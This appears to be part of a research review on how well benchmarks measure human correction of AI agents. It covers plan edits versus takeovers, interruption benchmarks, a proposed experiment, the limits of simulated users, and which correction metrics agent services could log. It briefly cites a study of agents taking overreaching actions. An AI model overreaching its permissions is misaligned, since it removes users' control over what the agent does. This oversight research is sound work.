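Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues noted that most benchmarks for agents do not test how well agents support human oversight. The few benchmarks that involve corrections each cover part of what is needed to compare kinds of correction.

In *Collaborative Gym*, Shao, Samuel and colleagues (2024) had 99 people work with a GPT-4o agent in 150 sessions. Their joint results beat those of an agent working alone in 86% of cases for travel plans, 74% for data analysis and 66% for reviews of related research. People could send the agent messages or change the shared work directly, and between 21% and 32% of their actions were direct changes. The study did not compare the effects of messages and direct changes.

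Collaborative Gym also has 312 tasks for simulated users, where the results depend heavily on how unfinished tasks are scored. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one type of collaborative agent averaged 0.65 out of 1 on the travel plans it finished, compared with 0.58 for an agent working alone. But the collaborative agent finished only 68% of the plans, while the agent working alone finished 99%. If unfinished plans count as zero, the averages are 0.44 for collaboration and 0.57 for working alone.

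CowCorpus, the data set in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, contains 400 runs in which 20 people used CowPilot. The person's actions took an average of 24 seconds out of 117 on ten standard tasks, and 14 out of 86 on tasks that people chose themselves. The researchers also measured how often and how late people stepped in, and how often they then let the agent continue (the handback rate), but not whether each intervention fixed the problem. The paper gives a total of 1,476 human steps, but its averages imply about 500, so the steps are worth recounting before the data is reused.

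The same study shows that accuracy can be misleading when interventions are rare. A program that always predicted "no intervention" was right at 85.3% of steps, as often as the best model the researchers trained.

InterruptBench, the web benchmark by Zou and colleagues, comes closest to measuring both benefit and harm. In each of its 165 tasks, the user's message arrives by default 60% of the way through, and the researchers compared each run with one that never received it. These are the results for added requirements with the best and worst of the six models:

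| Outcome | Claude Opus 4.5 | Mistral Large 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Succeeded only with the message | 70 | 27 |
| Succeeded only without it | 1 | 5 |
| Succeeded either way | 21 | 9 |
| Failed either way | 73 | 124 |

Opus succeeded on 22 tasks without the message and 21 with it, while Mistral's successes fell from 14 to 9. These numbers are small, so some of the drop may be due to chance.

Zou and colleagues also counted how many tasks each model completed within a given number of actions after the message. Opus completed about 50% within ten actions and 55% within thirty. If an agent has made no progress ten actions after a correction, the user should probably try something else.

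A newer test covers a different skill, knowing when to ask for help. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) gives coding and database agents incomplete instructions and scores their questions:

Ask-F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of questions that address a real gap in the instructions, and R is the share of gaps the agent asks about. If the instructions have five gaps and the agent asks ten questions, four of which each address a different gap, P is 0.4, R is 0.8 and the score is 0.53. If it asks only one question and that question addresses one gap, the score is 0.33. No leading model recovered more than a fraction of the performance it had with complete instructions.

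None of these benchmarks compares plan edits with takeovers, and the models they tested are no longer current. Participants in Collaborative Gym worked with a 2024 model, the best model in InterruptBench dates from 2025, and CollabSkill used models from early 2026, such as GPT-5.2 Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Newer agents probably follow corrections better, so the benchmarks' methods are now more useful than their scores. According to Collaborative Gym's *Enabling and Evaluating Human-Agent Collaboration*, CollabSkill's session records have been public since August 2026, so researchers could search them for different kinds of correction.

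### A fair experiment

Researchers could compare the two kinds of correction directly by running one current agent on resettable copies of real websites. They would record the agent doing each task, replay the run to a chosen step, and introduce one error there.

An error of intention changes the plan, for example from "find a direct flight" to "find the cheapest flight". An error of execution changes an action but not the plan, such as typing 06/07 to mean 6 July on a site that puts the month first. Chen and colleagues point out that a failure can become visible far from where it started. When researchers plant the error themselves, they know where it started.

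The agent would then continue under one of four conditions:

- nobody helps
- a person can only edit the plan
- a person can only take over
- a person can choose either method at any time

Each person would have four minutes per task, including reading and thinking time, starting when they open the agent's screen. They would get access immediately, after one minute, or after ten minutes, while the agent kept working. A third of the runs would contain no planted error, to measure how often people spoil correct work. Everyone would try all three methods in random order, without seeing the same task twice.

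Researchers need about 150 runs per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 60% and 75%. Three methods, two types of error and three delays make 18 groups, or 2,700 runs. Adding the runs without errors brings the total to 4,050 and the human time to at most 270 hours. A large laboratory could manage that, but repeated runs by the same person are not independent, so the study would need somewhat more runs.

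Afterwards, researchers could train one copy of the agent on the plan edits and another on the takeovers, then test both copies on new tasks with similar traps. They should also repeat part of the experiment with errors agents made naturally, because planted errors may be unusually easy to spot.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* is a precedent for this kind of comparison. Its researchers gave people the same seven overreaching actions and fixed their rules for excluding participants in advance. Their results also show how free choice can distort a comparison. People who had written their own permission policies approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40% for those who reviewed actions as they came up. But each policy determined which actions its author was asked about, so the two groups were not judging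 comparable sets.

Letting people choose the method creates the same problem. If they save takeover for the hardest errors, their takeovers will fail more often than their plan edits even if takeover is the better method. Researchers should therefore compare the whole free-choice group with the other groups, rather than compare methods within it.

### How the ranking can reverse

The following success rates are invented. They assume that everyone uses the full four minutes and starts without delay.

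| Condition | Errors of intention | Errors of execution | No planted error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No help | 10% | 20% | 100% |
| Plan edit | 80% | 45% | 94% |
| Takeover | 60% | 75% | 97% |
| Free choice | 76% | 70% | 96% |

Plan edits work better for errors of intention, gaining 17.5 points per minute compared with 12.5 for takeovers, because the person can replace a bad goal in one line, whereas the agent may go back to the old goal after a takeover. Takeovers work better for errors of execution, gaining about 14 points per minute compared with about 6 for plan edits. The plan was already right in these cases, so an edit helps only if the person works out why the agent failed to carry it out.

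Which method wins overall would depend on the mix of errors. With equal numbers of each type, takeover wins by 67.5% to 62.5%. If 80% are errors of intention, plan edits win by 73% to 63%. The two methods tie when 60% are errors of intention. The choice of tasks alone could therefore determine which method scores higher on a benchmark.

When the errors are evenly split, people who can choose freely between the two methods reach 73%, which is higher than with either method alone. They would reach 77.5% if they always chose the better method and lost no time deciding.

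The last column matters most when errors are rare. Suppose only 10 of every 100 ordinary runs contain an error, five of each type. Plan edits would rescue about 4.8 of the 10 faulty runs but spoil 5.4 of the 90 good ones, so people would do slightly more harm than good. Takeovers would rescue about 5.3 and spoil 2.7. People in an experiment expect errors and may interfere more than they would at work, but a test with only faulty runs would not show this harm.

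A delay in correcting the agent could also change which method works better. If the agent has already paid for a booking when the person steps in ten minutes later, editing the remaining steps won't recover the money. Taking control of the mouse will help only if the person can cancel the booking.

### Simulated users

Researchers often replace people with simulated users. A simulated user is a language model with a goal, some facts the agent lacks, and instructions to behave like a customer or colleague. It can take part in thousands of runs, so researchers can test corrections with many different delays and wordings, which would be too expensive with people.

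Simulated users tend to make the agent's job too easy. Zhou and colleagues had 451 people and 31 simulators play customers in the same 165 airline and shopping tasks, with the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. The simulators volunteered details early, cooperated when the agent made mistakes and rarely showed frustration. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of the GPT-4o simulator's. When the researchers told one simulator to behave more like the people they had observed, its overall score for resembling people fell from 71 to 65 out of 100.

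Simulated users can also make an agent look worse than it is. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose shopping tasks on which an agent had failed all five attempts with a simulated user. With American users, it succeeded on 31% of attempts. That gap is probably exaggerated, because tasks chosen for five straight failures would tend to go better on a sixth attempt, even with the simulator. On tasks the agent had completed in three of five attempts with the simulator, however, it succeeded on only 39% of attempts with people. Changing only the model that played the user changed the agent's success rate on the full set of tasks from 67% to 76%.

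People may do better than simulated users on hard tasks because they find ways around problems. In Collaborative Gym, people working with an agent finished every task, while simulated users working with the same agent finished between 74% and 97%, although the two groups had different tasks.

Simulating a person's corrections with a language model adds further problems. The model does not tire, so it may notice errors that a tired person would miss. If it resembles the agent, it may also misread a date such as 06/07 in the same way. In a simulated takeover, a second computer-use agent does the task, so success depends on how well that agent can click.

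Simulators are therefore better suited to testing what an agent does with a given correction, including whether it remembers the correction and whether it breaks anything else. People are needed to measure how often users notice errors, which correction they choose and how long they take. Zhou and colleagues suggest running the broad comparison with simulators, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the simulators' ranking holds. In a comparison of plan edits and takeovers, the smaller set should include both types of error.

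### What a service should log and publish

A company that runs agents can measure much of this in ordinary use. For approvals, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long people take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. For handovers, it recommends recording how long a person takes to respond and then to gain competent control, what the agent does in the meantime, and whether the work is intact afterward. The time to gain competent control is especially useful to measure for takeovers, because a person who has clicked "Take over" may still need a minute to understand the page.

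These records don't reveal the errors that people miss. The same document describes finding some of them by occasionally showing reviewers a wrong but harmless proposal, and blocking it before it takes effect if they approve it. A company could do the same with faulty plans.

It could then publish, for each type of task:

- plan edits, takeovers and stops per 1,000 tasks
- the typical and slowest response times
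- the share of each kind of correction that led to success, and the share that caused a new error
- the handback rate after takeovers
- how often the same error came back later
- the share of planted errors that people caught

Driverless car companies have refused to publish how often their remote staff intervene, partly because each company counts differently. AI agent companies could avoid that problem by agreeing on what counts as an intervention before they publish their numbers. They should also publish what caused the interventions, because counts alone are hard to interpret. Brecht and colleagues found that most of California's reports on disengagements contained too little detail to reconstruct what had happened.

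Anthropic has published how often users interrupt Claude Code and how often they let it work without approval. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites this research, including its finding that agents check in with users more often on complex tasks. Other companies could publish similar rates without revealing what any user was doing. Few corrections can mean that the agent works well or that its users have stopped checking its work, so an outside auditor should also examine a random sample of uncorrected tasks.
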